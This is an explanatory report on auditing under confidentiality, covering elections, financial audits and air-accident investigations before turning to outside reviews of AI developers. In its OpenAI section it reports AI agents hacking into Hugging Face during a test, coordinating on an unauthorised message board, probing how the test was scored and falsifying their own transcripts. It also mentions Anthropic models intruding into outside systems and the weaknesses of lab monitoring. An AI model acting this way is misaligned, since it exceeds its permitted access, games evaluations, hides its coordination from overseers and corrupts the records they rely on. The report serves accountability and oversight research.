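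An injured patient must still present enough facts to make the claim plausible before a court will order disclosure, which is hard if all the facts are in the company's log. The directive also applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover version 3.2 of the triage model, which the hospital has used since March.

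## How do elections, company audits and air-accident investigations verify without publishing everything?

The subpostmasters, and the families in the Tesla case, had to fight for records that others held. Elections, company audits and air-accident investigations also keep important evidence from the public, but they have rules about who may examine it and what everyone else gets instead.

| | What stays secret | Who can examine it | What the public gets |
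|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Which ballot belongs to which voter | Nobody; officials and party representatives see only anonymous ballots | Totals, audit rules and audit results |
| Company audits | The auditors' working papers | The audit firm and official inspectors | The accounts, the auditors' opinion and part of each inspection report |
| Air accidents | The sound recording from the cockpit | Investigators and a few technical experts | Findings, most of the factual evidence and the relevant parts of a transcript |

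### Ballots that nobody can trace

A voter should not be able to prove how she voted, even if she wants to, because anyone trying to buy or force her vote could demand the proof. Publishing scans of every ballot, even anonymous ones, carries some risk because a vote buyer could tell someone to choose an unusual combination of candidates in the minor races and then search the scans for it.

In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner proposed "evidence-based elections", in which officials must find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) divides the work into two stages.

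The first is a compliance audit, which checks whether the paper ballots are a complete and genuine record of the votes. Suppose a polling station received 1,000 blank ballots. If voters cast 640 and spoiled 12, there should be 348 left over, and the poll book should contain at least 640 signatures. Officials also compare the numbers on the ballot boxes' seals with those recorded earlier, and review the custody logs and storeroom video. They have to count the paper itself, because a total from the voting machines would not be an independent check on those machines.

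The second stage is a risk-limiting audit, which checks the machines' result against the paper. If that result has the wrong winner, the audit has a known minimum chance of leading to a full hand count, which replaces it. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that a wrong result survives, so with a limit of 5 per cent, the audit corrects a wrong result at least 95 per cent of the time.

### How 600 ballots can confirm an election

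The most widely tried method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*. It is called ballot polling because it works like an opinion poll of ballots. In a race between two candidates, let s be the reported winner's share of the vote. The auditors then do the following:

1. They start with a running total of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random from all those cast, read it and put it back.
3. If the ballot is for the reported winner, they multiply the total by 2s. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 2(1 − s).
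4. They repeat this until the total reaches 1/α, which confirms the result. If that takes too long, they count every ballot by hand.

Suppose the winner reportedly has 55 per cent of the vote and the loser 45, a margin of 10 points. The total starts at 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies it by 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the first three ballots are for the winner, the winner and the loser, the total goes to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.089. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the auditors stop when the total reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

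The rule works because the total behaves like a gambler's money. If the election was a tie, half the ballots multiply the total by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average it stays the same. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20, because a higher chance would make the average outcome worth more than the £1 stake. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

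If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the total grows on average by 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9, or about 0.005, per ballot. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, about 3, so the audit needs about 600 ballots. A sample of 600 with 330 for the winner, the reported 55%, gives a total of 20.2.

For a margin m, *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the approximate sample size as

2 ln(1/α) / m²

| Margin | Ballots needed on average, at a 5 per cent risk limit |
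|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

The formula for the sample size does not include the number of votes cast, so six hundred ballots are about as convincing for a country of 50 million voters as for a city of 50,000, provided that every ballot has the same chance of selection. But halving the winning margin quadruples the number of ballots needed, and in a very close race a full hand count may be simpler.

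According to Stark (2022), the method also can't handle separate samples from different groups of ballots, which some laws require, or samples in which auditors don't put each ballot back before drawing the next. Newer methods can handle both.

Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the machines save a record of how they read each one and officials can find the matching paper ballot to compare. At a 5 per cent risk limit, the number of ballots needed is about 7 divided by the margin as a fraction, as long as the audit finds no errors. A 10-point margin therefore takes about 70 ballots. Appel and Stark calculate that about 80 ballots would have been enough to confirm who came second in California's 2018 primary for governor, in which people cast more than 7 million. Most voting systems in use when they wrote could not match records to individual ballots.

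### Georgia and Texas in November 2026

Georgia audits elections by counting whole batches of ballots by hand and comparing the results with the machines' totals for those batches. After the election of 3 November 2026, officials audited 20 contests at a 5 per cent risk limit, as Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports. They counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, and 99.98 per cent of the votes they checked matched. The audit needed so many ballots partly because the number of batches required is roughly the same whatever their size, so auditing batches of 500 means counting about 500 times as many ballots as auditing single ballots.

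The public can check several parts of a risk-limiting audit without seeing who cast any ballot. Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) announced the place and hours and invited anyone to watch. For a runoff in June, a state official posted a hash of the batch-totals file on social media, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). Anyone could later hash the published file and compare the two hashes to confirm that the state had not adjusted the totals to fit the sample. In Colorado, a Democrat and a Republican in each county read the selected ballots together, as The Colorado Sun explains, and the state publishes every discrepancy with the ballot's number.

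The sample also has to be unpredictable, or a hacker could avoid the ballots that will be checked. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to choose the ballots when Texas started its first statewide risk-limiting audit on 18 November. The audit covered the Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico had won by about 12 points. Ballot polling would need roughly 420 ballots to confirm a margin of that size.

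Some people were unconvinced. Joe Oltmann, a podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count and the publication of every custody record. A full count would add very little certainty to a 12-point result, but the demand for records is more reasonable. Appel and Stark also want the results of compliance audits published, because without them the public has no reason to trust the paper ballots the auditors sample.

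### When the paper is wrong

If the paper record doesn't show what voters wanted, auditing a sample of it can't limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner. An audit could even replace a correct result with a false one. Appel and Stark call such audits "security theater".

Their main worry is ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print the voter's choices on paper. A hacked device could print a different name, and few voters would notice. In a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee, 47 per cent of voters did not look at the printout, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests. In an experiment that changed one vote on every ballot, only 7 per cent of participants noticed.

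If hacked devices change 5 per cent of the votes in one contest, and the 7 per cent of voters who check carefully get theirs corrected, the hacker still steals 4.65 per cent of the votes. Moving those votes from one candidate to the other shifts the margin by about nine points. Only about one voter in 285 would complain, and officials could not tell whether those voters were right, mistaken or lying.

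This limits what Georgia's full hand count of the 2020 presidential election can show. Officials counted about 5 million votes, and Good Morning America reported that the total differed from the machine count by 0.1053 per cent. That is excellent evidence that the scanners counted the paper correctly. But most of those voters had used ballot-marking devices, so the count could not independently establish that the paper matched their choices. Nobody has found that the devices changed any votes. Appel and Stark recommend hand-marked ballots, which avoid this doubt for voters who can mark a ballot by hand.

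### Opinions on company accounts

A company listed on a stock exchange publishes its accounts, and an outside audit firm publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. The working papers behind the opinion stay confidential. They can include customer contracts, salaries, takeover plans and the auditors' doubts about particular managers. A company would be less willing to give auditors its records if competitors could read them.

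The rules for audits are public. American auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. After closing the file, they may not delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason. Congress and regulators tightened these rules after staff at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, shredded documents in 2001.

Investors still can't see whether the auditors followed the rules, and they have some reason to wonder, because the company pays the auditors. Congress therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors choose some of each firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff.

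Their report has a public part and a secret part. The public part describes audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, but it doesn't name the companies. An investor can learn that a firm did poor work for "Issuer A", but not whether she owns shares in it. The secret part contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises and trains its staff. By law, the board may publish these criticisms only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months.

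This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems quickly, since doing so keeps them private. But investors have to wait, sometimes much longer than a year. The board completed a report on Deloitte in May 2008 but did not release its criticisms of the firm's quality controls until October 2011.

Like election audits, inspections depend on an unpredictable sample. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board employees helped senior staff at KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered working papers before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this and partly because employees had cheated in training exams.

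### Do inspections improve audits?

Inspectors found that large audit firms had too little evidence for their opinions on clients' internal controls (safeguards against errors and fraud) in 46 of 309 audits they examined in 2010, or about 15 per cent. The figure rose to 22 per cent the next year. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how firms responded. After inspectors reported more of these failures at a firm, it declared more clients' controls inadequate. It did so for clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the auditors were apparently finding real problems and not just protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors were doing more work.

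Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff's *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017) studied audit firms outside the United States. After the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board published inspection reports on some of them, those firms gained 4 to 6 per cent of the market from competitors that the board did not inspect. This is evidence that companies value an inspected auditor, but it doesn't directly measure audit quality.

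In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence in 39 per cent of the audits they examined, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest firms, the share fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and some of the improvement could come from inspectors choosing different audits.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees it, but the Senate dropped the plan. That July the commission asked the board's chair to resign, and in January 2026 it appointed a new chair and three other new members. The board began 2026 with a budget about 9 per cent smaller than the year before.

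### Wirecard

An auditor's clean opinion can hide a basic failure for years. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks could not be found. The money had probably never existed, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

Auditors normally confirm a bank balance by asking the bank directly. According to the Financial Times, EY failed for several years to do this with a bank in Singapore where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. The rule was sound, but investors could not see that EY wasn't following it. Outsiders would have known what to investigate if the published opinion had included one sentence explaining who had confirmed the cash.

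Secrecy also made it harder to learn from the failure. Germany's parliament appointed an investigator to examine EY's work, but kept his report classified. The public could read it only after the newspaper Handelsblatt published it in November 2021. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

### Recordings from the cockpit

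Air-accident investigators publish much more than auditors do. In the United States, the NTSB, which investigated the Boeing door plug accident, puts its factual reports in a public file, along with items such as maintenance records, interviews and flight data. It then publishes its findings and the probable cause. The main exception is the cockpit voice recording. By law, the board may not release the audio and may publish only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

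A small group listens to the cockpit recording and writes the transcript. It usually includes experts from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. The experts must keep what they hear confidential. People who disagree about who was at fault have to settle together what the crew said, much as a Democrat and a Republican read each ballot together in Colorado.

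The international rules, in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, are more flexible. They protect recordings and witness statements unless the responsible authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

Cockpit recordings are restricted mainly to protect candour. Pilots accepted the microphones on the understanding that the recordings would be used for safety. If their conversations could be broadcast or used in disciplinary hearings, they might speak less freely to each other, oppose better recorders or switch them off. The restriction may also spare families from hearing a relative die on the news.

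The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. A recorder runs automatically, so a pilot has less control over what it captures than over what he tells an investigator. Voluntary reports are therefore a better test of candour. Crews who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has received more than two million reports since 1976. This suggests that protection encourages people to speak, but not that every cockpit recording has to stay secret.

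Critics object that the public has to trust the investigators' choice of extracts. In July 2025, Indian investigators published a preliminary report on the Air India crash in Ahmedabad, which had killed 260 people. It paraphrased a single exchange, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other denied doing so. The report did not identify the speakers or include the rest of the conversation. Many commentators blamed the captain anyway, and pilots' associations protested. The short extract damaged the captain's reputation without letting the public check the accusation, though a longer transcript might have harmed the crew's privacy.

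Injured passengers may also need the recording in court. American judges can listen to it in private and give it to the parties under a confidentiality order if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a similar order in a case about an Air Canada jet that hit the ground short of the runway in Halifax. The recording could fill gaps in the pilots' memory of what happened. This exception seems sensible because it helps the people with the strongest claim to the evidence without making the recording public.

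Raji and colleagues cite a figure of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. Investigations explain only part of this low rate, alongside better aircraft, training and regulation, and nobody has measured how much keeping recordings secret contributes.

### What AI developers can't copy directly

All three fields settle their method before anyone knows the result, which makes people more willing to accept the outcome. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys in which a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect tax audits and pay in full. People from outside the organisation being checked also examine the underlying evidence, such as anonymous ballots, working papers or a cockpit recording. When that evidence is weak, election officials can count every ballot, auditors can refuse to sign, and accident investigators can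 demand more records.

Elections have the great advantage that the true result is in the ballot boxes, so anyone who doubts a sample can count the rest. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. The hospital could draw past patients at random and check how the triage model had ranked those who turned out to be critically ill. But a developer who says that its model will never help anyone build a weapon cannot check this claim in full, because there is no complete set of the questions that someone might ask a chatbot.

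Accountants can rely on detailed, slow-changing standards for what counts as cash or revenue. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that an AI standard written today is unlikely to be good enough in a year. They note that ChatGPT changed underlying models and gained the ability to handle images within a year, so an audit standard designed for its launch would soon have missed much of what it could do. They want a permanent board, like those in accounting and aviation, to keep revising the standards. Such a board would also have to keep its tests secret from developers. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems used to compare AI models. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers without the public knowing, which is similar to the case of KPMG's stolen lists.

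Air-accident investigators study an event that is over, and the wreckage stays as it is while they work. An AI developer may replace its model several times during a single review, and the only evidence of a harmful answer may be a log entry on the developer's own server.

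## How do outside reviewers check AI companies when the evidence stays confidential?

A developer can let a small group of outsiders read its confidential material and publish their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes making this routine for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, not only its products, because an unreleased model can still be stolen or cause harm when staff use it.

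### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has only read a few documents chosen by the company can vouch for much less than one who has interviewed its staff and inspected its computers. The proposal therefore grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". The right-hand column applies them to an invented example, in which a company claims that a monitoring program checks everything its AI agents do on its own computers.

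| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they might conclude about the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | The program caught most of the misbehaviour in the examples supplied |
| 2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a view of risks across the company | Staff also read the alerts and act on them, according to internal records and interviews |
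| 3 | Few assumptions taken on trust, and the full range of systems, processes and risks | The program also covers every computer on which agents run, which the auditors traced themselves |
| 4 | Enough access to rule out any deception that matters | The company also has no hidden group of unmonitored agents |

Level 1 corresponds to the best reviews as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For example, auditors would probably need something like the proofs of training to rule out a hidden training run, and nobody can yet produce those for a frontier model.

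The higher levels require access to the model's internals, the training process, the staff, records of management decisions and details of how computing power is allocated. To protect trade secrets, a company could show some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI program could read material too sensitive even for that and summarize it for the auditors, though they would then have to trust the program. Each audit report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically if one of its assumptions no longer held.

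The proposal also includes rules to keep auditors independent. They would have to disclose their financial ties to the company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would choose their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A body modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The hardest problem is payment, because an auditor has reason to please a client who pays them. The proposal mainly calls for urgent work on alternatives.

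When Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal, companies gave reviewers access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely saw. The companies could strongly influence a review's timing, scope and publication. Three of the many people who wrote the proposal work at METR, which carried out the best-documented reviews so far.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Donations fund it, but AI companies give it free use of their models. To reassure these companies, METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames.

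In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from its models. One section makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

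METR's staff read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report but received no other evidence for their review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will get weaker as Anthropic's models get more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

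The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But anyone who relied on the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, however carefully they read it.

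Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all their conclusions.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic's evidence included a small survey of how people used the model, and the survey's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider can find an error like this only by comparing the summary with the individual answers.

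Access improved later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The METR staff conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. This access looks much closer to level 2. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

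With this access, METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August report said about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone on one point. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would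 have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

### What the records of OpenAI's agents showed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when many of them broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

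METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first is a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second is a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

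The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened by matching the messages to the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggested that most were trying to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

The first set of about 285 transcripts would not have supported these numbers, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection leaves out agents that used the board but stayed away from the attack, so it can't show what share took part. After METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

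Even then, the logs did not give the time of each action. They gave only the approximate start and end of each agent's run, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agents had also communicated outside the board, though OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the same software. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

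More seriously, some of the agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators considered these agents much less reliable than human researchers and had difficulty checking their work. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent. The model mainly responsible was an internal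 one that OpenAI had since made inaccessible, so the investigators could not question it or test how it behaved under different conditions.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. Six of them closely resembled questions that METR had published before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several others:

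- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked

OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The figure of 1,200 covers one board during one week, so it is not a total for all such incidents at OpenAI.

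Preparing records for an outside reviewer can also show a company what it has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the review made the disclosure more complete before METR had drawn any conclusions. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

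The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### What companies publish about their own procedures

Companies also publish how they decide whether a model is safe enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal group of senior staff to recommend safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document explaining how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

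In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It also reported new technical limits on training. An outsider can check only a small part of this:

| What OpenAI has published | What an outsider can check without access | What it would take to check the rest |
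|---|---|---|
| A safety case supports each important decision | Whether the argument is sound, if OpenAI publishes it | The evidence behind the argument |
| A review comes before each new stage of use | The date of the public release | Dated records of the review, preferably with a hash lodged elsewhere beforehand |
| Leadership considers the advisers' recommendations | Nothing | The recommendations and the decisions |
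| Training of the most advanced models has no live internet access | Nothing | Inspection of the network |
| A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds | Nothing | A timed test, and a complete list of the jobs it controls |

The last claim is the most precise and would be the easiest to test, because an auditor could choose a job at random, order a halt and time it. The claim about internet access needs an inspection even if OpenAI is sincere. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

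### Can a reviewer afford to be critical?

Unlike air-accident investigators, who can demand records from a manufacturer, METR can only ask for them. The company decides whether to invite a reviewer, and it can direct attention away from its worst problems by limiting the dates and questions the review covers. The best response so far has been for METR to publish these limits. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, so readers know which questions no outsider has answered. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate, which was generous but did not give METR any right to return.

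Reviewers also have to consider whether companies will invite them back. In a footnote to its report on OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stands by its findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs access.

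There is some evidence that reviewers can still be blunt. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic still gave METR much wider access from August. In October, while its staff were still working at the company, METR published a similar criticism of Anthropic's case on misalignment. But published reviews can't show what a reviewer decided not to write. A company's right to veto reviews adds another problem, similar to logging only successful tests. If a company allowed eight reviews and blocked two, the public would see eight and couldn't tell how many had been blocked. The company and the reviewer could avoid this by announcing each review before it begins.

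Comparing several companies at once might also help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside their companies. If such studies became regular, a company that withdrew would attract attention. Standard terms and a legal duty to undergo audits would help more, because auditors would then have less to lose by criticizing a client.

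Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment even though it found the evidence for it far from adequate, and another reviewer might have refused to endorse the conclusion. Financial auditors have fixed forms of opinion for such cases, but the rules for AI auditors are still developing. OpenAI has announced its support for two Californian bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Until such standards exist, readers have to look at the reasons for a favourable verdict as well as the verdict.

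### Describing a redaction without revealing it

The most thorough of these reviews was also the one most affected by redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. This concern is legitimate, and withholding the material may even improve safety if it slows a race between companies. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts who might have interpreted it differently will not be able to examine it.

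METR has developed several ways to tell readers about redactions. It agrees with the company beforehand that it may disclose whether anything was redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on the hidden material. It then puts a short statement at the top of the report. In its report on OpenAI's agents, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. If the company refused to let METR describe an important redaction, METR could not truthfully make that statement, and its absence would warn readers.

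The November report on Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Such a table might show that a finding rests partly on confidential interviews, without revealing what anyone said in them.

Reviewers can mark smaller redactions in the text. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of its agents' original reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell an agent's words from the investigators' summary. It also replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]".

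A reviewer who has both the full and redacted versions of a company's report can also judge the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) later assessed the redactions in another Anthropic report against four criteria.

The most useful thing a reviewer can disclose about confidential evidence may be whether it raised or lowered their opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, wrote that the examples they withheld had lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Readers could then adjust their own view in the same direction without learning what the examples were.

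All these statements depend on the reviewer's judgement of what is important. METR might leave out a detail that made no difference to its estimate of catastrophic risk but would matter a great deal to an insurer or the victim of a break-in. METR could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text of its private report, so that a court that obtained the report years later could confirm that the text had not been changed.

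## When does a sound procedure matter more than full disclosure?

Anyone who relies on METR's reviews of Anthropic relies largely on METR's method, because Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence. In "Accountable Algorithms", Kroll and colleagues give four reasons why full disclosure often can't establish that an automated decision followed the rules: some secrets are legitimate, designers rarely build systems with outside checks in mind, some decisions involve chance, and many rules keep changing.

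### The limits of publishing everything

Like the tax authority, lenders have to keep their rules from people who would exploit them. They can't measure directly whether someone will repay a loan, so they use stand-ins such as credit history, and a borrower who knows the formula can improve the stand-in without becoming any more likely to repay. Some stand-ins are easier to manipulate than others, since a borrower can open a new credit card in minutes but can't easily double their annual income. Fear of cheating is therefore a better reason for secrecy when a rule relies on stand-ins that are easy to manipulate, though that is also a reason to find a better rule. The triage company has a good reason for secrecy because its test cases are medical records, but fear of cheating would be a poor one, since few patients can fake low blood pressure.

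Publishing a program's code also doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell how the program will behave. Experts often struggle to predict this from the code, and in machine learning the code contains only the training method, not the rule learned from the data. Testing helps, but even a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion combinations of answers. Mathematicians have proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it has a particular behaviour. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by building a program from small parts that are easy to test, or by writing it so that a mathematical proof covers every input. Both are much harder to do once the system is finished.

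Chance also limits what disclosure can prove. Publishing everything about the visa lottery still could not have ruled out a rigged draw. The most common obstacle is probably that rules change. Companies adjust search engines and spam filters when people learn to beat them, and some machine-learning systems change their own rules after every decision. By the time anyone has studied the published rule, the system may be using a different one.

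### What X's published code revealed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a test case for the arguments about hard-to-check systems and changing rules. In March 2023 it voluntarily published much of the code that chooses posts for users' timelines. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

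Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version from September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, ignoring code the timeline no longer used. In 13 places they could trace no further because they reached something X had not published, such as a model, a list or a setting.

| Part of the system | What outsiders can see in the code | What they can't see |
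|---|---|---|
| Age limit | X drops posts more than 48 hours old before ranking the rest | Nothing important |
| Ranking | A model predicts 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply, and the program adds up the predictions using weights | The model and the real weights |
| Replies from accounts the user doesn't follow | The program multiplies the score by 0.75 twice | Whether X really uses 0.75 |
| Paid checkmark | The ranking model receives it as an input | Whether it raises or lowers a post's score |
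| Unwanted posts | Filters can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam or violent | Grok's instructions, and whether the filters are on |

All 30 ranking weights in the published code are zero, so the code as published gives every post the same basic score. X sets the real values when the program runs. Grok may also label the same post differently on another occasion, so even with Grok's instructions and weights, an auditor would need the stored labels to work out why a filter removed a particular post.

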